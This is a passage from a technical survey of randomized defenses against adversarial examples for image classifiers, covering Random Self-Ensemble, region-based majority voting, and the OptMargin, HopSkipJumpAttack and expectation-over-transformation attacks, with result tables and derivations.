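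Convexity fails across the kinks, so the penalty no longer reliably measures how quickly the slope changes. For example, curvatures of $+5$ in one direction and $-5$ in another give a trace of zero, so noise adds no penalty on average even though the slope changes quickly in both directions.

Gaussian noise on the input does limit how sharply the averaged prediction can change, but the proof uses a different argument from Liu and colleagues'. The ECCV version of their paper mentions a very similar method by Lecuyer and colleagues, who analyzed it with differential privacy, a mathematical theory for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. Liu and colleagues thought robustness had more to do with regularization and ensembles, but only the privacy analysis produced a guarantee.

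### Removing one part at a time

An ablation tested what each part of RSE contributes by comparing four versions of VGG16 on CIFAR-10: an ordinary network, one with noise only in training, one with noise only at test time, and the full RSE.

When noise was added only at test time, accuracy on clean images was about 20%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network and 10% for random guessing. Predictions were averaged in this test, but averaging could not make up for weights trained without noise. The result also shows that this noise is far from small for an ordinary network, whereas the expansion describes small noise, which adds only a slight correction to the loss.

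The network trained with noise but tested without it lost accuracy under weaker attacks than the full RSE did. Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging at test time is crucial. But removing the test noise also gives the attacker an exact gradient, so the ablation cannot show whether the full RSE has a decision boundary further from the image or the attack was worse at finding it.

According to the paper, test-time noise disrupts attacks by perturbing the gradient, and it provides varied outputs to average. These two purposes conflict, because averaging more runs brings RSE closer to the expected classifier and leaves less randomness to disrupt an attack.

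More noise made the network more robust against strong attacks and less accurate against weak ones. Liu and colleagues compared four settings, from no noise up to 0.2 at the input and 0.1 at the inner layers, and chose the noisiest. Clean accuracy rose with the number of runs averaged and leveled off at about 10 runs, or fewer with less noise. Under weak and moderate attacks, averaging 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using a single run. Under strong attacks, where the average distortion passed 0.93, the single run did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that most noisy networks are wrong by then, so the average is reliably wrong, while a single run is sometimes right by luck.

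### Results against the C&W attack

The main tests used the untargeted C&W attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. The term that $c$ multiplies is therefore based on the right label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label.

These are the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack constant $c$ | RSE | Noisy training images, bounded activations | Defensive distillation | FGSM adversarial training | No defense |
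|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 75.06% | 49.88% | 27.00% | 30.38% |
| 0.03 | 86.06% | 47.93% | 17.69% | 9.81% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 30.94% | 4.56% | 4.13% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 20.69% | 3.13% | 3.69% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 13.50% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 2.19% |

The noisy-images method is the most similar to RSE. It adds Gaussian noise to the images during training, but not at test time. The C&W attack had already defeated defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. FGSM adversarial training is a weak baseline here. It trained on perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3, or about 26 to 77 brightness levels, and did worse than no defense at three of the five settings.

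RSE has a large lead throughout the table, but the values of $c$ do not measure distance. Without the usual search for a good $c$, the attack stops once the penalty for more distortion outweighs the gain, even if a little more distortion would produce a wrong label.

A linear classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the right label leads by 10 points and the boundary is 0.5 away, so the lead shrinks by 20 points per unit of distance. With $\kappa=0$, moving a distance $t$ toward the boundary adds $t^2$ to the attack's loss and subtracts $20ct$. This loss is lowest at $t=10c$, so the attack reaches the boundary only if $c$ is at least 0.05. Dividing all the scores by four leaves every label and boundary unchanged, but the attack now needs $c$ to be at least 0.2. At $c=0.1$, the attack succeeds against the first classifier and fails against the second, although the smallest perturbation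 that changes the label is the same for both.

Noisy training can shrink scores, as it does in the linear case, so part of RSE's lead in the table could come from smaller scores alone. None of the table's accuracies, including the 34.75% at $c=0.2$, is therefore a worst-case accuracy at any particular distance. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same first author, uses PGD for its tests because PGD controls distortion directly, while C&W does so only through its tuning constant.

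Scale probably doesn't explain everything. The ECCV version also reports that at an average distortion of 0.21, C&W succeeded more than 99% of the time against the undefended network and about 20% of the time against RSE. This comparison is more useful, although an average still allows some images far more distortion than others. RSE also did better than the same defenses with a second network on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of small photographs. The noisy-images method did worse than no defense on STL-10.

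The last experiment tested attacks on one picture of a ship, aiming at each of the nine wrong labels in turn. RSE required the largest distortion for six of them. Turning the ship into a car took a distortion of 2.61 with RSE and 0.31 without any defense, but turning it into a horse took 9.45 with RSE and 9.22 without. Because these results come from a single image, they are weak evidence for or against RSE.

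### How the attack dealt with the noise

All these numbers depend on whether the attacker optimized against the noise or was only hindered by it. According to the ECCV version, the attacker knew the randomization procedure and changed the attack's objective to account for it, following a proposal by Athalye and Carlini for attacking ensembles. The main text does not give the revised objective or the number of noise draws per step.

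Liu, Li and colleagues are more explicit about attacks on random networks. Their *Adv-BNN* puts Gaussian noise on the weights, learns how much each weight should get, and adds adversarial training. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on most draws of the weights $w$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta;w),y)\big].$$

Their attack runs PGD as usual but draws new weights at every iteration. The gradient from a single draw is correct on average but can point in a poor direction at any one step, so the attack needs many steps or more draws per step. If the RSE tests also used one draw per step, the accuracies in the table could be well above those under an attack with more steps or draws.

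The two versions of the RSE paper give another reason for caution. The December 2017 version describes a plain C&W attack, with no adjustment for noise, and lists an input noise of 0.4 for VGG16. The ECCV version describes an adapted attack and lists an input noise of 0.2. Yet all 25 accuracies in the table are identical in both versions, to two decimal places. Perhaps Liu and colleagues had already adapted the first attack without saying so, and the noise level changed only because they measured it on another scale. Or the ECCV version may have reprinted results from an attack that ignored the noise.

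The first version also claimed that RSE could "perfectly prevent" ZOO, an attack that works without access to the weights. ZOO estimates each slope by querying the classifier at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them. With RSE, the two queries use different draws of the noise, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the estimate for pixel $i$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{2s}\Big(f(x+s\,e_i,\,r_1)-f(x-s\,e_i,\,r_2)\Big),$$

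where $e_i$ changes only that pixel and $s$ is a small step. Liu and colleagues argued that this no longer estimates the gradient, however small $s$ becomes, so ZOO would not even converge.

The difference is noisy, but its average is still correct for the expected classifier. If single runs vary by 0.05 and $s$ is 0.01, each estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of about 3.5, which is too noisy to be useful. If the defender returns the average of 50 runs, as RSE does, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the attacker can reduce it further by repeating queries or taking larger steps. Noise therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs but doesn't prevent it. The ECCV version dropped the claim. *Adv-BNN*, written by the same first author a year after the claim was made, states only that random outputs can significantly increase the number of queries.

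### Comparison with PGD adversarial training

The strongest defense compared with RSE appears only in the ECCV version. Mądry and colleagues train a network on adversarial examples that PGD generates afresh throughout training, here with an L∞ limit of 8/256, or about 8 brightness levels. Liu and colleagues compared its accuracy with RSE's at distortions from 0 to 0.05. The PGD-trained network was slightly more accurate but took about ten times as long to train, because each training step needs several extra gradient computations to build the adversarial examples, while RSE only has to draw some noise.

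RSE loses part of that saving at prediction time, because each prediction takes 10 to 50 runs and the PGD-trained network needs only one. For a classifier that labels millions of images, prediction could easily take more compute than training. The comparison also favors RSE if the attack handled RSE's noise badly, because the PGD-trained network has no randomness and gives the attacker an exact gradient. Later tests of RSE used PGD with averaging over the noise, which made it possible to check whether the two defenses were really that close.

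## Region-based classification: a majority vote around the input

Unlike RSE, which needs a network trained with noise, region-based classification uses an ordinary trained network. It takes a majority vote over the network's labels for many noisy copies of the input. Cao and Gong (2017) presented the method in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC). It relies on the first of the two hopes for noise, that an adversarial example sits in a thin misclassified region surrounded by correctly classified inputs.

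### One handwritten zero

Cao and Gong first measured how a classifier labels the points around an adversarial example. They took one handwritten zero from MNIST and attacked it with three versions of C&W, which respectively minimize the perturbation's L2 size, its L∞ size and the number of altered pixels. They ran each version once for each of the nine wrong labels, producing 27 adversarial examples. They then sampled 10,000 random points around each example, moving every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the base classifier's labels.

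The network labeled almost all the points around the original image zero, the correct label. It also assigned zero to most of the points around most of the adversarial examples, even though it misclassified the examples themselves.

This noise is much larger than the attack's perturbation. Its typical L2 length is $0.3\times\sqrt{784/3}\approx 4.8$, while the L2 version of C&W needed an average distortion of 2.0 in the later tests. The result fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that only noise well above the size of the distortion gets an image fully out of an adversarial pocket. But the result comes from a single digit and from attacks that stop as soon as the label flips.

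### The vote and the size of the cube

For an input $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the region is a small hypercube, cut off where it would leave the valid range:

$$B(x,r)=\{\,y\in[0,1]^n : |y_i-x_i|\le r \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

The defense draws $m=1{,}000$ points uniformly from this cube, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common label. This estimates which label fills the largest share of the cube.

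If $r$ is too small, the cube around an adversarial example may contain none of the correct class's region, and if $r$ is too large, the cube reaches into other classes even around ordinary images. Cao and Gong choose $r$ using 5,000 clean images held out of training. They start at zero and increase $r$ in steps of 0.01 until the vote becomes less accurate than the base classifier, then go back one step. The search uses no adversarial examples, so it doesn't require guessing which attack will be used.

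This gave $r=0.3$ for MNIST and $r=0.02$, about 5 brightness levels, for CIFAR-10. On test images, the vote was exactly as accurate as the base classifier, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, but every prediction takes 1,000 runs of the network. The cube is also fifteen times narrower for CIFAR-10's color photographs than for MNIST's digits, so the vote can correct much less on CIFAR-10.

### Why the boundary has to curve

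If an adversarial example lies past a straight decision boundary, most of its noisy copies keep the wrong label, however close it is to the boundary, as in the earlier linear example. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show that a vote over Gaussian noise leaves a linear classifier unchanged.

A curved boundary can give a different result. Let $z_1$ be the part of the noise that points away from the boundary, deeper into the wrong class, and let $z_2,\dots,z_d$ be the parts that run along the boundary. If the boundary bends gently, a noisy copy keeps the wrong label when

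$$t+z_1>\frac12\sum_{i=2}^{d}k_i z_i^2.$$

Here $k_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, which is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend. It is positive where the boundary wraps around the wrong class, so that this class bulges toward the clean image, and negative where the boundary wraps around the right class. For uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$, each $z_i^2$ averages $r^2/3$. If $\bar k$ is the average curvature over all these directions, the vote restores the true label roughly when

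$$\frac{(d-1)\,r^2\,\bar k}{6}>t.$$

Very slight curvature is enough, because its effect adds up over thousands of directions. On CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$ and $r=0.02$, the left side is $0.2\,\bar k$. An example 0.01 past the boundary therefore gets its true label back if $\bar k$ is above about 0.05, the curvature of a circle of radius 20. The noise is only about 0.64 long, so such a boundary looks flat along any single direction. Correcting an example 0.1 past the boundary takes ten times as much curvature.

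He, Li and Song (2018) provide direct evidence of this curvature in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. Starting from an adversarial example, they moved in each of 1,000 random directions on CIFAR-10, or 1,568 on MNIST, until the label changed. If the boundary were straight, only half of the directions would ever cross it. From low-confidence C&W examples, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class.

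Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary bends both ways at every point they examined, so the vote depends on the average curvature left after opposite bends partly cancel. They also found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, which should weaken the vote's effect but does not eliminate it. In He and colleagues' tests on low-confidence C&W examples for CIFAR-10, the vote was 79% accurate with a PGD-trained network and 71% with an ordinary one.

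Part of the vote's success on MNIST may have a simpler cause. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, and the cube stops at 0 and 1, so noise can move these pixels in only one direction. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to a small value $\delta$, the average of its noisy copies rises by only $\delta/2$. Halving this part of the attack could restore some labels even if the decision boundary is straight.

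### Adversarial examples made for the base classifier

In an extended version of their paper, Cao and Gong tested six targeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong labels for every image. They assumed the attacker knows the network, $r$ and $m$. But a count of labels has no useful gradient, so they made every adversarial example against the base classifier and then tested it on the majority vote.

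These are the attacks' success rates:

| Targeted attack | MNIST, base classifier | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, base classifier | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, L2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| C&W, L∞ | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| C&W, fewest pixels | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| JSMA | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |
| FGSM | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| Repeated FGSM | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |

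JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, repeatedly picks the one or two pixels that most push the classifier toward the target label and changes them by a fixed amount.

The C&W figures, which look excellent, measure only how well a finished perturbation survives noise it was not designed to survive. Low-confidence C&W also stops right at the boundary, where the vote is strongest. Attacks that alter the input more do better. On MNIST, JSMA altered an average of 72 pixels, compared with 19 for C&W, and fooled the vote nearly three times as often. Cao and Gong noticed this pattern and wrote that evading the vote might require a different optimization problem from the one these attacks solve.

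An attacker who accepts any wrong label also does much better. For the L2 version of C&W, the success rate rises to 19% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, trying nine different targets per image can't explain the rise, because only about two of the 900 targeted examples (0.2%) succeeded. For most of the other successes, the vote must have produced a wrong label that the attacker wasn't aiming for. In the same test, FGSM succeeded 80% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

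### The price of a more confident attack

An attacker can push C&W examples further past the boundary by raising $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ around 20, C&W fooled the vote on every MNIST example, with perturbations about 70% larger on average than at $\kappa=0$. On CIFAR-10, reaching a 100% success rate took perturbations twice as large. The attacker still made these examples against the base classifier, and raising $\kappa$ was the only adjustment for the noise.

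Cao and Gong count this as a success for the defense. They aimed to make attacks less successful or more visible without losing clean accuracy, rather than to eliminate adversarial examples. The vote preserves clean accuracy and forces the attacker to add more noise. They also point out that some of the altered digits, such as a 2 pushed toward 9 or a 4 pushed toward 0, no longer look like their true class to a person. These images shouldn't count as adversarial examples, so the attack's true success rate on MNIST is below 100%.

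This is a reasonable argument for digits, but it doesn't carry over well to photographs. The average C&W perturbation on CIFAR-10 had an L2 size of 0.19. The vote forced the attack to use larger perturbations, but even doubling the size to 0.38 changes a typical color value by less than 2 brightness levels out of 256, which nobody would notice.

The figures of 70% and 100% also overstate how much larger the perturbations must be, because they use one value of $\kappa$ for every image. Cao and Gong ran another test in which the attacker tried several values and kept the smallest perturbation that worked on each image. This also succeeded every time. The average L2 size was 2.65 on MNIST, 32% more than the 2.01 for the base classifier, and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, 44% more than the base classifier's 0.18.

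Cao and Gong also tried a cruder attack, which multiplies a C&W perturbation by a constant. Its best success rate was 64% on MNIST, with the perturbation doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, at 2.8 times the original size. Larger multiples succeeded less often because they pushed the example past the target class and into another. Scaling a perturbation is a weak adaptive attack because it involves no test of how the noise affects the example, and their own high-confidence C&W attacks had already produced better results. Cao and Gong nevertheless present the scaling results as evidence that the defense withstands attacks designed for it.

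### OptMargin: attacking a small copy of the vote

He and colleagues built the vote into the attack. Their method, OptMargin, looks for a single small perturbation that fools the base classifier at 20 points around the adversarial example:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ell_i(x'),$$

$$\ell_i(x')=\max\Big(Z(x'+v_i)_y-\max_{j\neq y}Z(x'+v_i)_j,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Each term $\ell_i$ is the untargeted C&W loss at $x'+v_i$, which stays positive as long as the right label $y$ has the highest score there. He and colleagues set $\kappa=0$. The vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{19}$ have the same length and point in random orthogonal directions. The last vector, $v_{20}$, is zero, which ensures that the example also fools the base classifier without noise. All 20 vectors stay fixed during the attack.

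Each of the 20 terms depends on an ordinary network whose gradient the attacker can compute. The attacker sums these gradients to find how to move $x'$ so that all 20 points get a wrong label, without needing a gradient of the vote itself.

He and colleagues tested it on 100 images from each dataset, using Cao and Gong's values of $r$ and a vote of 100 points. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and in brightness levels for CIFAR-10:

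| Images | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy with vote | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Low-confidence C&W | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |

The vote corrects most of the low-confidence C&W examples but almost none of the OptMargin ones. OptMargin's distortion is 37% larger than C&W's on CIFAR-10, where the change stays close to one brightness level. On MNIST, the distortion more than doubles and becomes visible, but He and colleagues report that the original digit is still easy to recognize. This weakens the argument that an attack on the vote has to turn the digit into something else.

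In this test, the vote was also slightly less accurate than the base classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, scoring 93% against 96%. The difference is only three images out of 100, and it probably arose because $r=0.02$ came from Cao and Gong's network rather than this one.

A smaller test on 450 ImageNet photographs gave similar results. The vote was 66% accurate on clean images, 64% on low-confidence C&W examples and 16% on OptMargin examples. The average OptMargin distortion was about a quarter of a brightness level.

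He and colleagues also compared OptMargin with high-confidence C&W at $\kappa=40$, which needed distortions of 0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10. The comparison exaggerates OptMargin's efficiency because $\kappa=40$ is higher than necessary. Cao and Gong had reached 100% on MNIST with about half that value, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a lower value would reduce the distortion. OptMargin is better designed for the problem, but high-confidence C&W had already beaten the vote.

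### Why 20 points beat a vote of 100

A larger vote can't fix this problem, because a wrong label fills most of the cube around an OptMargin example.

The attacker needs the 20 fixed points to represent the points that the defense will draw later. He et al. chose the vectors so that a random perturbation would likely lie in the region between them. That can't be the whole explanation, because 19 vectors span only 19 of the 784 dimensions on MNIST and 19 of the 3,072 on CIFAR-10. On average, less than 3% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those dimensions.

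The curvature formula suggests a better reason. Whether noise restores the true label depends on a sum over all the directions along the boundary. In high dimension this sum is nearly the same for every random draw, so a few points are enough to measure it. An example deep enough in the wrong class to withstand noise in 19 random directions will therefore usually withstand it in others.

OptMargin also leaves a safety margin. Its fixed points lie about 1.7 times as far from the example as a typical vote sample on MNIST, and 2.7 times as far on CIFAR-10. It tries to fool the network at all 20 points, while the attacker only needs a majority of the vote. If the network still labeled half of the surrounding points correctly, it would mislabel all 20 independently drawn points about once in a million tries. The fixed points aren't an independent sample, since the attack fits the image to them,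 but aiming for all 20 rather than half leaves room for some overfitting.

Fixed samples don't always work this well. When Xie and colleagues used C&W to attack random resizing, it overfitted to their 21 fixed patterns. Resizing and shifting move the whole image, so an attacker probably learns less about one pattern from another than about one noisy copy from another. Expectation over transformation avoids this overfitting by drawing new samples at every step.

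The attack also adds proportionally less computation than the defense. Optimizing over 20 points multiplies the computation for each attack step by 20, while the vote multiplies the computation for each prediction by 100, or by 1,000 with Cao and Gong's setting. The attacker still does more total work per image, with up to 4,000 optimization steps. The slowest case took about 8 minutes per image on one graphics card.

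OptMargin reduced the vote's accuracy to 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10 even when the base classifier was trained with PGD. However, the attack had no fixed distortion limit and needed an average distortion of 4.08 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Against FGSM on MNIST, adding the vote lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 94% to 54%.

### Later attacks on the vote

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) later showed that an attacker needs only the final label for each query, not gradients. The attack finds a point near the decision boundary, uses the labels of random points around it to estimate which way the boundary faces, and then moves the adversarial example closer to the original. The vote is nearly deterministic away from its boundary, so these labels are mostly reliable. Close to the boundary they vary from one query to the next, which slowed the attack slightly and required a coarser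 search.

On MNIST, with 2,000 queries per image, *HopSkipJumpAttack* fooled the vote for 82% of images using perturbations of L∞ size at most 0.3, and for 93% using perturbations of L2 size at most 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack that was tailored to the defense and used the base classifier's gradient at a randomly perturbed input. The vote's lack of a gradient, which had led Cao and Gong to test only transferred examples, therefore offered little protection.

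Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, used that kind of white-box attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. The attack succeeded, but noise slowed it down. With noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the target label's average probability took about 35 steps to reach 0.6, and with noise of up to 0.2 it took about 100. Against defenses without randomness, it reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. The attack also had to distort the images more when the noise was greater.

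These figures are for a weaker defense than Cao and Gong's, because Sharad and colleagues classified one noisy copy instead of taking a vote. They argue that a vote would give the same results, since the attacker can aim to fool a majority of the samples. They are right about the outcome once the wrong label wins more than half of the draws. Before that point, a single draw can give the wrong label while the vote would still give the right one, so the number of steps could differ.

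### What still sets OptMargin examples apart

He and colleagues also asked whether OptMargin examples still look like clean images when a much larger neighborhood is examined. They compared the distances to the decision boundary in random directions and the classes on the other side. OptMargin examples were farther from the boundary than low-confidence C&W examples, but typically closer than clean images. Adversarial examples also tended to have the same neighboring class in most directions, though this pattern was much weaker for OptMargin.

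On MNIST, no single distance threshold separated OptMargin examples from clean images. He et al. therefore trained a small neural network on all the distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighboring classes. On MNIST, the network wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD-trained base classifier, these error rates were 3.6% and 1.2%, but the test used only 100 clean images and their adversarial counterparts.

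OptMargin fools the vote without reproducing the surroundings of a clean image. A defense that checks these surroundings would be slow, since measuring the distance to the decision boundary in 1,000 directions took around 70 seconds per image in the slowest experiment. Its accuracy would also depend on the attack. A detector trained and tested on FGSM examples for CIFAR-10 missed 32.9% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of clean images. None of the attacks tried to imitate the boundary distances around a clean image, and He and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do so.

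## Expectation over transformation: attacking the average

OptMargin looks for an image that fools the network at 20 fixed noisy points. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is an older and more general attack that works on any random change to the input that the attacker can sample. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed it to make physical objects that a classifier gets wrong from almost any angle.

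### A turtle labeled as a rifle

Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when someone prints and photographs them, because angle, distance, lighting and camera noise all alter the image before it reaches the classifier. EOT treats these effects as a random transformation $t$ and optimizes the average result:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

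Here $T$ is the distribution of transformations, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants, $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. The transformations combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, changes in brightness and Gaussian noise. They tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new transformations. The classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. It gave the right label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the originals.

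For solid objects, the transformation is a computer rendering of the object in a random pose, and the attacker controls the color pattern on its surface. In a given pose, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of colors in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The group then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to be classified as "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice and something else 16 times. A baseball with a pattern designed to be classified as "espresso" got that label 59 times and the correct one 10 times.

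The paper concludes that defenses based on randomly transforming the input are not secure. The turtle result makes this plausible, because resizing a picture by up to 32 pixels changes it far less than walking around an object changes the view. But a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the changes to some of the images and objects were visible. Researchers still had to test whether EOT could defeat a particular defense within its stated perturbation limit.

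### Moving the gradient inside the average

In a random defense, the defender applies the transformation. The attacker wants the gradient of the expected output $\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]$, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around this by exchanging the gradient and the expectation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

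With a finite number of patterns, this is just the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If pattern $t_i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$\nabla_x\sum_i p_i f(t_i(x))=\sum_i p_i\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Random resizing is such a case. For Gaussian noise the sum becomes an integral, and the exchange still holds if the output has no jumps and its slopes are bounded. Kinks in the network don't affect this, because the noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

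The right side is an average of ordinary gradients, each of which the attacker can compute by backpropagation. Averaging a sample of them gives an unbiased estimate.

The derivation also assumes that the probabilities $p_i$ don't depend on the image. Stochastic activation pruning breaks this assumption because it computes the pruning probabilities from the activations, which depend on the image. The product rule then adds a second term, $\sum_i f(t_i(x))\nabla_x p_i(x)$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left this term out and averaged the ordinary gradients over 10 draws per step, which they found useful enough for an attack.

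### The attack as a loop

Combined with PGD, EOT works as follows:

1. Draw $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from the defense's distribution of randomness.
2. Run the network on the current image $x^s$ with each draw, and average the output probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss of that average, $g^s=\nabla_x L\big(\tfrac1k\sum_i f(x^s,r_i),\,y\big)$.
4. Take a small step, $x^s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^s)$.
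5. Project the result back within the allowed distance of the original image, and return to the first step with new draws.

When the loop ends, the attacker tests the image on draws that the attack never used.

Each step takes $k$ times as much computation as a step against an ordinary network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that this extra computation shouldn't count as robustness. If finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second defense is slower to attack but has just as many adversarial examples.

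### How averaging recovers the gradient

Suppose one coordinate of the gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across random draws. The average of $k$ draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt k$, so if the errors are Gaussian, its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\big(0.1\sqrt{k}\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. One draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, 10 draws 62%, 100 draws 84% and 1,000 draws 99.9%.

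The attacker doesn't need every sign to be right. If all 3,072 coordinates of a small color image behave like this one, a single draw moves about 1,658 of them the right way and 1,414 the wrong way. The step is poor but still makes progress on average.

Many small steps with one draw each therefore also average out the noise. Over 1,000 steps of size $\alpha$, a coordinate moves about $80\alpha$ in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of about $32\alpha$. If the mean gradient stays the same and the coordinate doesn't hit the distance limit, it ends up on the right side of its starting point 99.4% of the time. This is slightly worse than one gradient averaged over 1,000 draws, because taking the sign at each step discards the gradient's size.

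The steps must be small compared with the distance limit. If $\alpha$ is a quarter of the limit, a few unlucky draws can move a coordinate from one end of its range to the other. In the same example, the coordinate's average position settles at only 26% of the limit in the right direction, however long the attack runs. With steps of 1% of the limit, it settles at 94%, but only after well over 1,000 steps.

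An attack that uses few random draws and few steps can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. This is stochastic gradient masking, in which the defense seems robust because one random draw gives a poor estimate of the true gradient.

The number of draws needed depends on the defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond 10 per step. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that gains leveled off at around 16, but that even 32 draws worked better when combined with a separate smoothing of the loss. More draws make the gradient more accurate, but the attack can still follow an accurate gradient to a local peak and get stuck there.

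By contrast, accuracy in *DRIFT* (2025) was still falling at 20 draws. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the defended network's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at an L∞ limit of 1 brightness level, and by about 19 points at limits of 4 to 8 levels. At 8 levels, the increase from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.3 of those points. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), however, found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own random defense, and concluded that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. No fixed number of draws can therefore serve as a standard for every defense, and it is more useful to check whether doubling the number makes the attack any stronger.

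### Averaging probabilities, losses or scores

An attacker can average the network's probabilities and then compute the loss, or compute a loss for each draw and average those. The difference can decide whether the attack works. Take two labels, and let $p_i$ be the right label's probability in draw $i$ and $s_i$ the amount by which its score leads. Since $\nabla p_i=p_i(1-p_i)\nabla s_i$, the two gradients are

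$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac1k\sum_i p_i\Big)=-\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\nabla s_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

$$\nabla\Big(-\frac1k\sum_i\log p_i\Big)=-\frac1k\sum_i(1-p_i)\nabla s_i.$$

Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.9 in one draw and 0.01 in another. An attack that averages the losses gives the second draw about ten times the weight of the first, so it works mostly on a draw where it has already succeeded. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the first draw about nine times the weight of the second.

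Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attack the average probability for a similar reason. They note that Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses, without much success. The original EOT objective also averages logarithms, but of the target label's probability. This objective puts the most weight on draws where the target is not yet the top prediction, which suits an attacker who wants a turtle to look like a rifle from every angle.

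Salman and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a sample average gives a biased estimate of the gradient. The bias is harmless for an attack with steps of fixed length, because dividing by $\sum_i p_i$ changes the length of the estimated gradient but not its direction. They used up to 128 draws per step and found little improvement beyond that.

A third option is to average the raw scores, or logits. This matches a defense that averages logits, as *Stochastic Security* (2020) does, but it can mislead an attacker if the defense takes a vote across draws. If the right label leads by 50 points in one draw and trails by 5 in each of nine others, its average lead is 0.5 points, but it loses nine of the ten votes.

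### When the defense takes a vote

A count of votes stays constant under tiny changes to the image and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The exchange of gradient and expectation fails here because the probability that a noisy copy gets a certain label changes smoothly with the image, even though each copy's label does not.

Salman and colleagues therefore attack the average probability, which has a useful gradient, and find that the resulting adversarial examples also work well against the vote.

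They also tried a method that uses only labels. For Gaussian noise $\delta$ with noise level $\sigma$, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\nabla_x\,\Pr\big[c(x+\delta)=y\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbf 1\{c(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where $c$ is the base classifier's label and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker averages the noise vectors that kept the right label, which reveals the direction in which that label becomes more likely. The estimate is unbiased, but the attack was weak in practice, and Salman and colleagues suspected that its variance was too high.

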